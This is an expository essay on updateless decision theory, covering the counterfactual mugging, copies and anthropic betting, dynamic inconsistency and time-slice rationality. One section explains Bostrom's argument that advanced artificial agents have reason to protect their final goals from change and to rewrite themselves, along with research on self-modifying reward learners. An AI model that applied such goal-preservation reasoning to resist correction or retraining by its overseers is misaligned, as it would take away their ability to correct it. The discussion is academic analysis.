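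The agent who accepts counts the same evidence twice. It uses the calculator's answer to favour the world where X is true, then counts 99 times as many betting copies in that world, though the calculator's reliability accounts for both. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that identical learning programs could learn the same mistake if each were rewarded by the copies' total winnings. For each true statement, 99 programs would each get a reward of 99, while for each false one, a single program would get a penalty of 1,000. The rewards would outweigh the penalties by nearly ten to one, even though betting loses money overall.

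Another reader thought the double counting was justified, because the number of copies who bet along with you is a real effect of your decision. But the calculation with prior weights already includes that effect. You could also avoid the mistake by keeping the update and counting only your own bet, as a causal reasoner would. Christiano thinks an evidential reasoner can't do this, because if you care about all the copies and they decide as you do, you have to add up what happens to them.

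### What becomes of updating?

Christiano concludes that updating describes part of the expected utility calculation and shouldn't be done beforehand. In the correct sum, each world keeps its probability of 0.5, which is multiplied by the share of copies who see "true" in that world. This gives 0.495 and 0.005, a ratio of 99 to 1, so you bet as if you were 99% confident in X, even though the calculation never sets the probability of X to 0.99. If a belief is just the odds at which someone would bet, this belief is a result of the calculation rather than an input.

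He admits that this sounds odd, since updating seems like one of the most basic rules of reasoning. But he argues that the usual justifications for it concern which bets to accept or how many observers would see what you see. They justify updating when you bet, and perhaps when you predict what you will see next, but they don't establish what weights an impartial agent should give whole universes before it adds up the consequences of its choice.

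The correct sum can also be described as caring about people instead of worlds. You give each possibility half of your concern, divide that half equally among its N copies, and then drop every copy who saw "false". The remaining concern is 0.495 where X is true and 0.005 where it is false. If you weight each remaining copy's winnings by your concern for that copy, the bet again scores −4.5. The double counter uses these shares to reweight the worlds and then counts the people in them again.

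An impartial agent can still care about the copies who saw "false". They aren't offered the bet, and the others' choice doesn't affect them, so the agent can leave them out of the sum however much it cares about them. An agent following Fallenstein's conditional rule also refuses the bet, because each world contains somebody who sees "true" and the weights stay at one half each.

### Two copies and a button

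To test whether an agent still cares about people who saw something different, we need a choice that affects them. Christiano describes someone split into two copies, A and B, who live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each copy has a button. If A presses it, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses it, nothing happens.

Suppose first that neither copy knows which one it is. They will make the same choice, and each is as likely to be A as B. Pressing has an expected value of 0.5 × −$1 + 0.5 × $2 = $0.50 for each, so even a selfish copy presses.

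Then each copy sees its letter. Only A's choice has any effect. If A cares only about itself, it now refuses, because pressing costs it $1. If it cares about B's money as much as its own, it presses, for a total gain of $1. In general, it presses if it cares about B's money more than half as much as its own.

A learns nothing new from the letter about what the button does or whether B exists. A selfish copy changes its mind because, before reading the letter, it might have been B and so had a stake in B's winnings, and now it knows that it isn't B. Christiano therefore treats updatelessness, at least in cases like this, as a feature of an agent's preferences. Updateless agents care about all copies of themselves, including those who made different observations, while ordinary selfish agents care only about copies who have seen the same things. He is less sure of this than of his diagnosis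 of the calculator case.

If both copies want as much total happiness as possible, A presses the button both before and after seeing its letter, because the button creates more happiness than it takes away. So when everyone affected is real, an impartial agent can learn exactly who it is without giving up any of its concern for others. The conflict comes from self-interest, which attaches to a different person once A knows that it is A.

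Even selfish copies could gain by promising beforehand to value each other's welfare. Christiano notes that any two agents could benefit from such an agreement, but that A and B are unusually well placed to make one because they start out identical and the fair terms are obvious.

### People who might have existed

Now suppose that only one of the copies exists. A sees its letter and is told that pressing will cost it a real dollar, for the sake of a B who was never created. Christiano agrees that pressing feels strange, but he thinks the strangeness comes from using the word "exist" carelessly. He asks in what sense A doesn't exist if B was created and gets $2 because of what A would have done. He also asks what we should say about a version of A who reasons the same way and wrongly concludes that it is real.

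Fallenstein reached a similar question through a variant of the counterfactual mugging. A predictor tells you that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. In 2010 Fallenstein argued that you shouldn't pay, because everyone has always seen a blue sky and so nobody has ever had a reason to become someone who pays.

Fallenstein later took the opposite view. If the sky had turned green, you would never have existed as the person who grew up under a blue one. The predictor might still have worked out what that person would do, and rewarded people in the green-sky world accordingly. If merely possible people reason, "I have experiences, so I exist, so the green-sky world can be ignored," the people under the green sky lose the reward. Real people can't reason this way without merely possible people doing the same, because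 they are the same people with the same way of thinking. Fallenstein claims only that the idea of possible experiences that nobody has is useful for thinking about such cases, not that there really are such experiences.

The argument is easiest to accept if the predictor works by simulation. In the original counterfactual mugging, suppose the predictor simulates asking you for $100 if the coin lands tails. Someone in the tails world then sees exactly what you see, so your observation doesn't exclude that world. If you think you are equally likely to be the real person and the simulation, paying is again worth $450 on average. But the simulation never receives the $1,000, so you have a reason to pay only if, as a simulation, you would care about the person outside who does.

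*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers extending this to predictors that don't simulate anyone. One possible justification is that whether you should identify with something depends only on how it behaves or functions, so perhaps you should treat a prediction that is certain to match your choice as an exact copy of you. That is a large assumption. A predictor might know from long experience that people with your habits refuse to pay, and it is hard to believe that its record of this might be you, deciding whether to hand over $100.

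In an ordinary sense, something can also have effects without existing. Suppose an engineer works out that a bridge would collapse and builds a different one. What the first bridge would have done affected what the engineer built, but nobody concludes that the first bridge exists. Someone who refuses to pay could likewise say that the person under the blue sky is merely possible, and that the predictor acts on facts about what that person would do even though the person doesn't exist.

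This gives "does not exist" a clear enough meaning, but it doesn't show that you can leave the other world out of your decision. Unlike the bridge, you are deciding what someone in your position does, and the predictor's reward depends on that decision. When a reader suggested that updating means excluding worlds where you don't exist, Christiano proposed excluding worlds where your decision has no effect. Excluding worlds this way could never change a decision. The stallholder's ordinary sunny world would drop out, along with most of the worlds that people ignore every day, but the tails world in the counterfactual mugging would stay in. Christiano still thinks it unclear whether a selfish agent should be updateless when the person who benefits has made a different observation. The answer depends on whom the agent cares about, regardless of whether those people exist.

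## Why does dropping concern set an agent against its earlier self?

An agent that updates can want one thing before a coin lands and the opposite afterwards, even though it knew the possible outcomes in advance. The counterfactual mugging is the standard example. In Nesov's version you get no warning, but suppose you hear about the game the evening before the toss.

That evening you give the heads worlds and the tails worlds a weight of 0.5 each, with dollars standing for utility. If you are going to pay, you lose $100 on heads and receive $1,000 on tails, because the predictor foresees that you would pay. That policy is worth 0.5 × −100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450. If you are going to refuse, no money changes hands, so that policy is worth $0, and that evening you hope that you will pay.

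In the morning the coin lands heads. Conditioning on this sets the weight of the tails worlds to zero and raises the weight of the heads worlds to one. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0, so you refuse. A good predictor knew the evening before that you would refuse, so you never had a chance of getting the $1,000.

You need only a little remaining concern for the tails worlds to make paying worthwhile. If you keep a fraction k of your original concern for them, paying is worth 0.5 × −100 + k × 0.5 × 1,000 = 500k − 50, which is positive when k is above 0.1. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate either. If it is right with probability r, a policy of paying is worth 500r − 50 and a policy of refusing is worth 500(1 − r), so paying is better in advance when r is above 0.55.

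You would pay to bind yourself and later pay to be released. The evening before the coin toss, a device that forced you to pay would be worth up to $450 to you. After heads, you would give up to $100 to have it removed. A locksmith could sell you the device for $10 and the key for $90, and since the predictor would foresee you buying the key, you would end up $100 poorer on heads and $10 poorer on tails. If you foresaw this too, you could avoid the loss by not buying the device, but then you would refuse to pay after heads.

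An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* when it wants its later self to do one thing and the later self wants to do another, though nothing unforeseen has happened. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a test for this, which is whether an agent offered an early commitment would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. The stallholder who switches to soup after seeing the forecast passes the test, because the plan she would have committed to already included the switch.

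### Cards and threats

The conflict can arise without a mysterious predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it. An opponent who knows how she thinks then states a probability p that her card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.

If she draws a low card, showing it brings p down to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, p stays at 0.5 and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws. Before the deal, she prefers never to show. Once she sees a low card and updates, she would rather show it, which saves her 25 cents but costs her counterpart with a high card 75 cents.

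Threats create a similar conflict. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of Alice, who warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Suppose she loses 10 from a theft and another 20 if she retaliates, and that Bob always steals from people who wouldn't retaliate but has only a 5% chance of stealing from someone who would. Alice then loses 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 on average if she would retaliate, and 10 if she wouldn't. After a theft, though, retaliating only adds 20 to her losses. If she updates on the theft, she stops caring about the worlds where her reputation deterred Bob, so she doesn't retaliate.

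### Soto's explanation

In 2024, the researcher Martín Soto explained the reversal as a change in what the agent cares about. Before you see the coin, you don't know which world you will end up in, so you "care" about both, and the expected value counts both equally. When you see heads, you conclude that the tails world doesn't exist and stop caring about it. Soto compares this to a change in your utility function, from one that covers both worlds to one that covers only the heads world. An agent whose utility function is going to change has obvious reasons to disagree with its later self.

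The mugging is one of the cases where conditioning and indifference always lead to the same choice, even though Soto puts "cares" in quotation marks and his version of the story includes a belief that the tails world isn't real. Suppose you never update, but a drug in your morning coffee makes you indifferent to everything that happens in tails worlds. After heads, you would refuse to pay, because paying scores −50 and refusing scores 0. The evening before, you would have the same reason to pour the coffee away as an ordinary updater has to avoid seeing the coin.

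Soto's comparison explains why a rule that looks like good reasoning can produce behaviour usually associated with weakness of will. Ghirardato's axioms didn't reveal the agent's conflict with its earlier self, because they compare acts that the predictor has made impossible.

### Is it like hitting the snooze button?

The best-known cases of dynamic inconsistency involve impatience. Economists often model people as *hyperbolic discounters*, who value a future reward roughly in proportion to its size divided by the delay. To such a person, $100 in one week is worth as much as $200 in two weeks.

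Suppose someone values a sum of money by dividing it by the number of weeks until it arrives, and must choose between $100 on one date and $200 a week later. A year before the first date, the smaller sum is worth 100/52 ≈ 1.9 and the larger 200/53 ≈ 3.8, so they plan to wait. Half a week before the first date, the smaller sum is worth 100/0.5 = 200 and the larger 200/1.5 ≈ 133, so they want the $100. The same thing happens when people set an early alarm and then hit the snooze button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes, prefers one more indulgence first.

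In both cases, the earlier self sees the change coming and would pay to prevent it. A discounter's preferences reverse because time passes, which it can't do much about, while an updater's reverse because of news. As Christiano has pointed out, an updater can sometimes avoid this by not looking at the evidence. If the predictor let you seal your answer in an envelope before you saw how the coin landed, you would gladly write "pay".

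They also differ in who bears the loss. The person who fails to save grows old without enough money and regrets it. If you refuse to pay the predictor, you keep your $100 and may never wish you had paid. The loss falls on your counterpart in the tails worlds, which you have stopped caring about. A friend trying to persuade you to pay can't appeal to how you will feel later.

*Exponential* discounting, the usual cure for preference reversals over time, doesn't help either. An exponential discounter cuts the value of a reward by the same proportion for each week of delay. At 10% a week, the later $200 is always worth $180 at the date of the earlier $100, however far off both dates are, so the preference never reverses. But an exponential discounter who updates will still refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, where all the money could change hands at the same moment.

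News makes updating hard to compare with impatience in an experiment. Researchers who test for time inconsistency often ask people what they want in advance, then ask again later. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) examines what such designs can identify when people may have learned more between the two questions. Someone who planned on salad for Thursday and then orders stew may have found that Thursday was cold. In the mugging, we know what the news was, and it explains the change. Your earlier and later selves still conflict, because the earlier one considered this news and wanted you to pay on hearing it.

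### The case for preventing the change

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about the motives of advanced artificial agents, that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals from changing, because it is more likely to pursue them in the future if it still has them then. He calls this *goal-content integrity*. The argument applies to an updater who expects a counterfactual mugging and whose values will change if it sees heads. By its present weights, a successor who will pay is worth $450 and one who will refuse is worth nothing, so if rewriting itself costs less than $450, it should become an agent that won't update on the coin.

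Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, since an intelligent agent routinely changes its subgoals when it learns something. The $450 is at stake on either reading, even though conditioning seems to be a similarly harmless change on the belief reading. Someone who regards the weights purely as beliefs would still pay the evening before to become a person who pays on heads. The care reading only makes this less surprising.

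An agent can accept this argument and still use evidence. The stallholder wants her later self to hear the forecast and pack soup. She has a reason to interfere only if a predictor stocks the sunny stall, and then she wants her later self to choose what to pack using the weights she gave each world before the forecast. Dai proposed a theory with this feature in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent in that theory does no explicit updating, and the first example is the counterfactual mugging.

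Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an argument like Bostrom's succeeds. They studied agents that learn from rewards and can rewrite themselves, and found that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of rewriting itself and judges the future by the utility function it has now. An agent that judged the future by whatever goals it would have by then might swap a difficult goal for an easy one and count that as a success. The person deciding the evening before the toss meets both conditions, but only because they got a warning. *Embedded Agency* similarly says that updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

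Locking in your values may seem a little tyrannical, and one of Christiano's readers compared it to brainwashing someone into agreeing with you. Christiano generally wants to respect his successors' preferences, but he thinks cases like the mugging are unusually clear. The evening before, you have an even chance of becoming someone who cares only about heads worlds or someone who cares only about tails worlds. It would be worth paying to replace that gamble with a successor who gives some weight to each. A successor who weights them equally is you with your values unchanged, so keeping your values is also a fair compromise between the two people you might become, although the one who sees heads may not be grateful for it.

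*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a different objection, that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal does worse at achieving it, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. This seems right if you have already seen heads and refuse. It is less convincing about the evening before, when you still care about both outcomes of the coin flip and someone offers you the device for a dollar. If you turn it down and keep your values overnight, you have passed up a cheap means to something you still want.

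Bostrom also lists situations where an agent might deliberately change its final goals. In one, storing part of a utility function takes more resources than that part is likely to be worth, so the agent can discard it. An agent with limited memory might reasonably stop caring about excluded worlds for this reason. Every glance out of the window excludes an enormous number of them, and hardly any will ever matter to a choice. If your chance of meeting this predictor is one in a million, being ready to pay is worth about a twentieth of a cent.

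### Intending and binding

You may want to bind your later self to pay, but Anthony DiGiovanni points out in *Against dynamic consistency* that merely intending to pay doesn't do this. He doesn't object to binding yourself if you really can, and he describes ordinary cases where people can. For example, if you promise a friend to keep a secret, your conscience will probably make you not want to tell it later, even when you are fairly sure you would get away with it.

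Unlike lasting concern for the tails worlds, a conscience of this kind gives you a new reason, in the world you are in, to do what your earlier self wanted. Someone who would feel more than $100 worth of shame at breaking a promise will pay after heads even if they don't care about the tails worlds at all. Similarly, in another of Bostrom's exceptions, an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify this so that they will make deals with it.

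DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine having a comparable feeling about money that is already visible. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but many people would find it just as hard to feel guilty about a coin that landed the other way. If he is right, people who have resolved to pay in a counterfactual mugging may be overestimating what their resolution is worth.

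### What it is too late to save

Even an agent that can rewrite itself at will preserves only the concern it still has when it does so. Suppose three separate muggings, each with its own coin, are planned for the same day. You see the first coin land heads, and then you learn how to stop updating. You now have reason to become someone who pays if the second or third coin lands heads, which is worth $900, but no reason to become someone who pays on the first. By the weights you gave each possible world before the first coin landed, refusing to pay on it forgoes another $450. Your later selves will share your current values, so they won't want to recover that money either.

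You stop caring about the ruled-out worlds at a time that depends on how you reason. In one version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor scans you, tosses the coin, and later simulates you from the scan to find out what you would do. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes when causal and evidential reasoners would accept a commitment to pay.

| When the offer comes | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
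|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Commits | Commits |
| After the scan, before seeing the coin | Declines | Commits |
| After seeing heads | Declines | Declines |

Before the scan, the causal reasoner's commitment affects what the predictor copies. After the scan, the copy is fixed, so committing has an expected cost of $50 and can't cause any gain. The evidential reasoner still treats its commitment as evidence about what the simulation will do, and stops wanting to commit only when it learns that the coin didn't land tails. The table assumes that neither reasoner suspects it might be the simulation.

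Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Can you control the past?* that you can in a sense control events you have no causal influence on, such as what a perfect copy of you writes on a whiteboard light-years away. A causal reasoner denies this, and a reader of the essay argued that such an agent could not repair itself by adopting a better theory. In Newcomb's problem, the repaired agent would take only the closed box if the predictor had studied it after the repair, but would still take both boxes if the predictor had studied it beforehand.

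Nesov explained this by treating a causal reasoner as an agent that doesn't care about anything outside its future, the region its actions can still affect. As time passes, more events fall outside that region, and the agent becomes "numb" to them. If the agent rewrites itself, it stops losing concern but doesn't recover the concern it has already lost, because to do so it would have to want something it no longer wants.

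Nesov's remark is about causal reasoning, so it applies to conditioning only by analogy. A causal reasoner stops counting an event when it can no longer affect it, and an agent that conditions on evidence stops counting a world when the evidence rules it out. The table shows that these happen at different moments. In both cases, an agent that locks in its values partway through will permanently ignore whatever it has stopped counting by then, so what it ignores depends on when it acted.

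"Numb" may be too strong a word, though. A man whose friend died last year hasn't stopped caring about her just because he can't help her. He would be glad to learn that she hadn't suffered. A causal reasoner can likewise hope that the closed box is full while insisting that its choice doesn't affect whether it is. We can correctly predict which trades the agent will refuse by describing it as numb, but we can predict the same refusals by saying that it is wrong about what its choices can achieve. If we always prefer the first description, it becomes difficult to say that any agent has made a mistake, since every loss could be a success by some stranger set of values.

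### Freezing and rewinding

Dai raised the problem of lost concern while discussing ordinary selfishness. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to design a selfish agent. Two of them, AIXI and the agent that stops caring about anyone who hasn't made its observations, were discussed earlier. The third is updateless and has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent, so it always cares about whoever fits the description.

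Only the agent with the built-in description is stable. It will pay in the counterfactual mugging if its counterpart in the tails worlds also fits the description. The other two refuse, and both would choose to change themselves if they expected the problem. Nobody is born with such a description, but Dai thinks we may have begun with one of the unstable designs and since turned ourselves into the stable one.

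Suppose Ada, an agent whose concern shrinks with each observation, wakes in a hotel with seven other guests. At first she knows nothing about her room and cares equally about all eight people. When she sees that she is on the upper floor, she cares only about the four people there, including herself. When she sees that her room faces the sea, she cares about only two. Once she reads the number on her door, she will care only about herself. A switch by her bed would take 2 units of utility from her and give 1 to each of the other guests.

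| When Ada decides | People she cares about | Value of using the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 |
| After seeing the floor | 4 | −2 + 3 = 1 |
| After seeing the sea | 2 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| After reading the number | 1 | −2 |

Suppose Ada has seen the sea but not the number, and can now edit her own values. Dai describes two options. If she *freezes* her values, she will keep caring about herself and one neighbour, whatever she reads on the door. If she *rewinds* them, she goes back to an earlier row of the table. If she rewinds all the way, she cares about all eight guests and is no longer selfish.

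Freezing is clearly better by her present values, because it protects the neighbour, whereas rewinding would turn her into someone who uses the switch, and she now rates using it at −1. The argument from preserving one's goals always favours freezing, since an agent that follows it protects its current values, however it came to have them. An agent that had rewritten itself one observation earlier would have used the switch.

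According to Dai, an artificial agent that judged its decision theory by that same theory would freeze. People seem able to do something else, which he calls "normativity" or "philosophy". Ada might decide that it was a mistake to let her concern shrink every time she noticed something about her room, and want to undo it even though this goes against her present values. Dai also considers a third option, keeping our unstable values because we don't want our way of making decisions to be too alien. He doesn't choose between the three, and concludes that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

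When Dai later asked Christiano about this, Christiano said he would want to keep caring about his copies after learning which of them he was, if that were possible, but didn't particularly want to undo earlier changes. He added that ordinary moral arguments might lead to much the same result as undoing them. Moral argument seems more promising for Ada too. She could come to care about the other six guests because they matter as much as she does, without supposing that her values from before she opened her eyes have any special authority.

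Rewinding also assumes an impartial starting point. One of Dai's readers suggested instead that an infant first forms the idea of a person, with a body and a mind, and then learns concern for itself and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly it feels other people's emotions. Since we usually feel others' emotions less strongly than our own, we end up somewhat selfish. If this is right, people never went through an impartial stage "before the first observation", and their concern never shrank from everyone to themselves.

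### A coin from before you were born

In Fallenstein's blue-sky mugging, that missing stage causes a practical problem. The toss that could have made the sky green took place a million years ago. The predictor now asks you for $100 and says it would have given $1,000 to people under a green sky if it had predicted that you would pay. If you give each colour a weight of 0.5, a policy of paying is still worth $450.

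Fallenstein had long found it convincing that anyone who expected a counterfactual mugging would choose to become someone who pays, but devised this case to find out whether that was the only reason to pay. Here the sky has always been blue, so there was no time before the toss when an updater still cared about the green-sky worlds and could have committed to paying. An updater who acts on the values they held at any moment of their life will refuse. They will pay if they act on the values from before their first observation, but nobody has ever actually weighted the worlds that way.

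DiGiovanni accepts that an earlier self might sensibly persuade itself to become updateless, but he objects when people extend this argument from commitment to cases where no earlier self existed to want it. Fallenstein came to think that you should pay anyway, partly because of the argument about merely possible people and partly because updating went so badly wrong in the button case. Neither reason requires that anyone could have promised to pay.

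An earlier self may have a little more room to commit than this suggests. One of Fallenstein's readers pointed out that a person can know the colour of the sky without yet knowing what it implies. Suppose you learn today that a predictor will visit tomorrow, and that it pays people under one colour of sky $1,000 if people under the other colour would give it $100. You know the sky is blue, but you think people under a blue sky are equally likely to be the ones who pay or the ones who receive. An evidential reasoner in your position who expected their green-sky counterpart to reason the same way would value a joint policy of paying at $450 and would commit to it today. A causal reasoner wouldn't, since nothing you do today can affect what someone does under a green sky. If the predictor arrives without warning and explains the whole arrangement at once, neither you nor your counterpart can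 commit beforehand.

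## Does this make not updating the default?

An agent that never had a chance to commit can still pay in the blue-sky mugging if it has some other reason to act on the weights it gave each world before its first observation. On the care reading, it may not need such a reason, because those weights are part of what it cares about, and people don't usually have to justify continuing to care about something.

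1. The weights an agent gives to possible worlds are part of its fundamental values.
2. Learning a fact gives an agent no reason to change its fundamental values.
3. Conditioning on a fact changes the weights, because every excluded world drops to zero.
4. So an agent that learns a fact should keep its weights and follow the policy they favour, unless it has some special reason to update.

Such an agent still uses evidence, just as the stallholder does when she plans a load for each forecast.

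### What the argument depends on

The claim that facts give no reason to change fundamental values is open to doubt. A reader of DiGiovanni's 2024 paper *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objected to people locking in their present outlook, and asked whether you would have wanted your ten-year-old self to be able to do the same. Most adults would say no, because they think experience has improved their values as well as their beliefs. When you see a coin land heads, though, you learn which world you are in but nothing about how much people in the other worlds matter.

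So the argument depends mostly on the claim that the weights are values, which determines whether updating or not updating needs an explanation. Suppose a woman sees a cloudy sky and still gives clear mornings a weight of 0.6. If the weights are beliefs, she has failed to learn something, and we would ask her why. Now suppose a man finds out that he is in Leeds, not Lima, and immediately stops caring about people in Lima. We would ask him why too, since his location has no bearing on how much they matter. If the weights measure how much someone cares about each world, a person who updates on a coin toss is like the man in Leeds and has the same thing to explain.

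DiGiovanni rejects the claim. He holds the mainstream view that only one possible world is real, and he doesn't think that forming beliefs about it means deciding how much to care about different worlds. He grants that it is a mystery why the world is the way it is, but doesn't think we can infer from our confusion that other worlds exist. Anyone who agrees with him can accept the rest of the argument and keep updating.

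One of Dai's two reasons for the care reading, that it makes sense of an agent that keeps consulting its original weights, is also of little use here. It only appeals to people who already think agents should keep consulting those weights, so using it to show that they should would be circular. His other reason, that values can be arbitrary in a way that beliefs can't, isn't circular in this way.

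Keeping your weights also doesn't guarantee that you will follow the policy they favour. Suppose you have seen heads and still care about the tails worlds as much as before. If you are a causal reasoner, you think your counterpart there gets some fixed amount X whatever you do. Paying is then worth 0.5 × −100 + 0.5 × X and refusing is worth 0.5 × X, so you refuse. To have a reason to pay, you must also think that your choice and the predictor's forecast are linked.

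That connection can matter without any concern for the other party. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both inform. If the other prisoner is a psychological twin who is certain to choose as you do, you might stay silent purely to shorten your own sentence. To pay in the counterfactual mugging, an agent needs both the concern and the connection, and the care reading covers only the concern.

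Soares and Fallenstein defend choosing by policy without appealing to what the agent cares about. They argue that a policy-chooser can always imitate an updater, because doing whatever an updater would do is one of its available policies, but an updater can't always imitate a policy-chooser. After heads, for example, an updater can't adopt the policy worth $450. They conclude that policy-choosers outperform updaters wherever the two act differently. This is true if we score both by the prior, but almost trivially, since a policy-chooser picks whatever scores highest by the prior. An updater who has seen heads can ask why the prior should still be the standard.

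### Caring about wherever you happen to be

Someone who updates might say, "I care about the worlds I could be in, and I always have." Her rule stays the same while the worlds it covers change, like that of a football supporter who cheers for whatever town she lives in. If an indexical rule like this can be a fundamental value, then updating doesn't change fundamental values, and the argument for making not updating the default fails.

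In 2022 Paul Christiano used a story about a bell to ask whether treating updating as a change in what we care about is more than a redescription. At seven in the morning, he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at eight. If either the Paul who hears the bell or the Paul who hears silence has to stub his toe, he doesn't mind which. Just after the bell rings, he would much rather it were the Paul who hears silence. Most people would say that only his beliefs have changed.

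So Christiano imagines instead that someone copies him at seven and sends one copy to a city where the bell will ring and the other to one where it won't. Both copies are real, yet the one who hears the bell still loses interest in the other's toe. Just before the copying, he knew there would be two of him and cared about both, which counts against saying that he only ever cared about himself and wasn't sure which copy he was.

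Christiano sees no difference between saying that his preferences change and saying that he has fixed preferences about "the real me", a phrase whose meaning changes. He compares himself to a creature that wants to create beauty on Monday and joy on Tuesday. On Monday, it has good reason to prevent the change if it can. On Tuesday, it isn't irrational for pursuing joy, and it has no special reason to return to Monday's project. This challenges the last step of the argument for the default, because even if your values changed for no good reason, you may have no reason now to act on the old ones.

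He applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The small box holds $1,000. A predictor has put $10,000 in the big box only if it expects you to leave the small one alone whatever you see. You see that the big box is empty. If you care only about your own future, you have a good case for taking the $1,000, because there is no possible world where you see an empty box and then walk away with $10,000. Before you looked, you would have had reason to pay up to $9,000 to become someone who leaves the small box alone.

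One of Christiano's readers pointed out that leaving the small box makes the version of you who sees a full box more likely to exist, but that version has the $10,000 anyway. In the counterfactual mugging, your counterpart exists either way, and your policy determines whether they get $1,000. So someone who cares how well their counterparts do, but not which of them exist, could pay in the mugging and still take the small box.

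Christiano's answer also depends on what is at stake. The copy who would rather the other one stubbed his toe might still give up $1 so that the other gets $2, if both would use the money to do good. When only one of the two worlds is real, he thinks a mind could reasonably care or not care about people in the other. He says his preferences about himself aren't stable but his altruistic ones roughly are, partly because he isn't sure that this is the real world. He no longer finds updating plausible as a basic principle of decision theory, but he also doesn't think the value of stable preferences gives you much reason to leave the small box. On his view, neither updating nor not updating is the default, and the choice depends on what the agent cares about.

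Dai agrees that differences in values explain much of the disagreement about updateless theories, but he doesn't think this makes the dispute merely verbal. An agent with indexical values would have a reason to get rid of them if it could rewrite itself. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he explains that updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by assuming that agents have no such values. Its utility function assigns a number to a whole history of the world, so it can permanently give one person in that history more weight than another, but it can't give extra weight to "whichever of them turns out to be me". People do seem to have such preferences, and Dai considers how to handle them an open problem.

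Indexical values are most plausible when they are selfish. DiGiovanni says he updates for another reason, that he cares only about the real world. Dai is puzzled about why you would want to overrule your later self if you are sure that only one world is real, since that self knows more about it. Overruling your later self would make sense if your concern kept shifting to whichever worlds you might still be in, but Dai finds that a strange way to be altruistic.

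DiGiovanni answers that the later self has different incentives because of what it knows, and that it would be confusing to call this a difference in values. He seems to be right. The evening before the mugging, you want the predictor to expect you to pay. Once it has made its prediction, you no longer have that reason to pay. So earlier and later selves can conflict even if the weights are only beliefs, and the conflict alone doesn't show that the weights are values.

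### Owing nothing to yesterday

Some philosophers accept that your earlier self disagrees with you and ask why that should matter. Hedden (2015) argues in *Time-slice rationality* that when assessing someone's rationality, we should treat the same person at two times much as we would treat two different people. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman says its two central claims are that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time, and that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

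Hedden (2012) thinks that what you ought to do depends only on your present state of mind. If you give a friend pills that you have good reason to think are painkillers, in one sense you did what you ought to, even if they turn out to be rat poison. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, he concludes that your options at any moment are only the decisions you can make at that moment, so we can't call a sequence of bets accepted on different days rational or irrational. When a bookmaker takes ten cents from the stallholder, he exploits two decisions, each of which may have been reasonable when she made it.

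DiGiovanni uses this view against updateless theories. One of his examples is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert and meets a driver who will help only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay him in the city. The hitchhiker would gladly set up a bomb that would blow off their arm if they failed to pay. Carlsmith asked why they shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni thinks this is like asking why your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, doesn't burn $5 when the driver meets her in the city and demands it. You are already safe, so she would gain nothing by burning it.

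This comparison leaves out the prediction. The driver rescued the hitchhiker because of what he expected the hitchhiker to do, whereas your mother's behaviour had nothing to do with the rescue. If he had rescued you because he foresaw that she would burn $5, people who think the hitchhiker should pay would probably also think she should burn it.

An updateless agent might reply that it is still choosing a policy, and that paying is the most profitable one. DiGiovanni objects that paying is the most profitable policy only under uncertainty that the agent no longer has, so the reply is circular. That is fair, but someone who insists on judging by what the agent knows now is also assuming a standard. DiGiovanni more or less concedes this in his defence of updating, where he says he can't tell someone they are wrong if they take it as a basic principle that decisions should be best according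 to some prior.

Hedden's view undermines the argument for the default, because "keep your weights" is a rule about how today's values should relate to yesterday's. But conditioning is also such a rule, so Hedden rejects it too and would replace it with a rule about what to believe given your current evidence. If the weights are beliefs, the replacement is enough to justify dropping the excluded worlds, since someone who knows the coin landed heads should be certain that it did.

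If the weights measure care, it is hard to see what the replacement would be, because evidence doesn't determine how much you should care about something. On Hedden's view, an agent that wakes up after heads and doesn't care about the tails worlds breaks no rule about its past, and neither does one that still cares about them. Time-slice rationality therefore removes the presumption against updating but doesn't create a presumption in favour of updating.

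You could also treat your earlier self as another person and still want to honour their wishes. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that these puzzles involve something like "cooperating with your past self", a consideration from outside decision theory. On this view, paying the predictor is more like being loyal to a friend than like avoiding a mistake. That may be an attractive way to live, but it is hard to see why it would be rationally required. There is also no past self to cooperate with in the blue-sky mugging.

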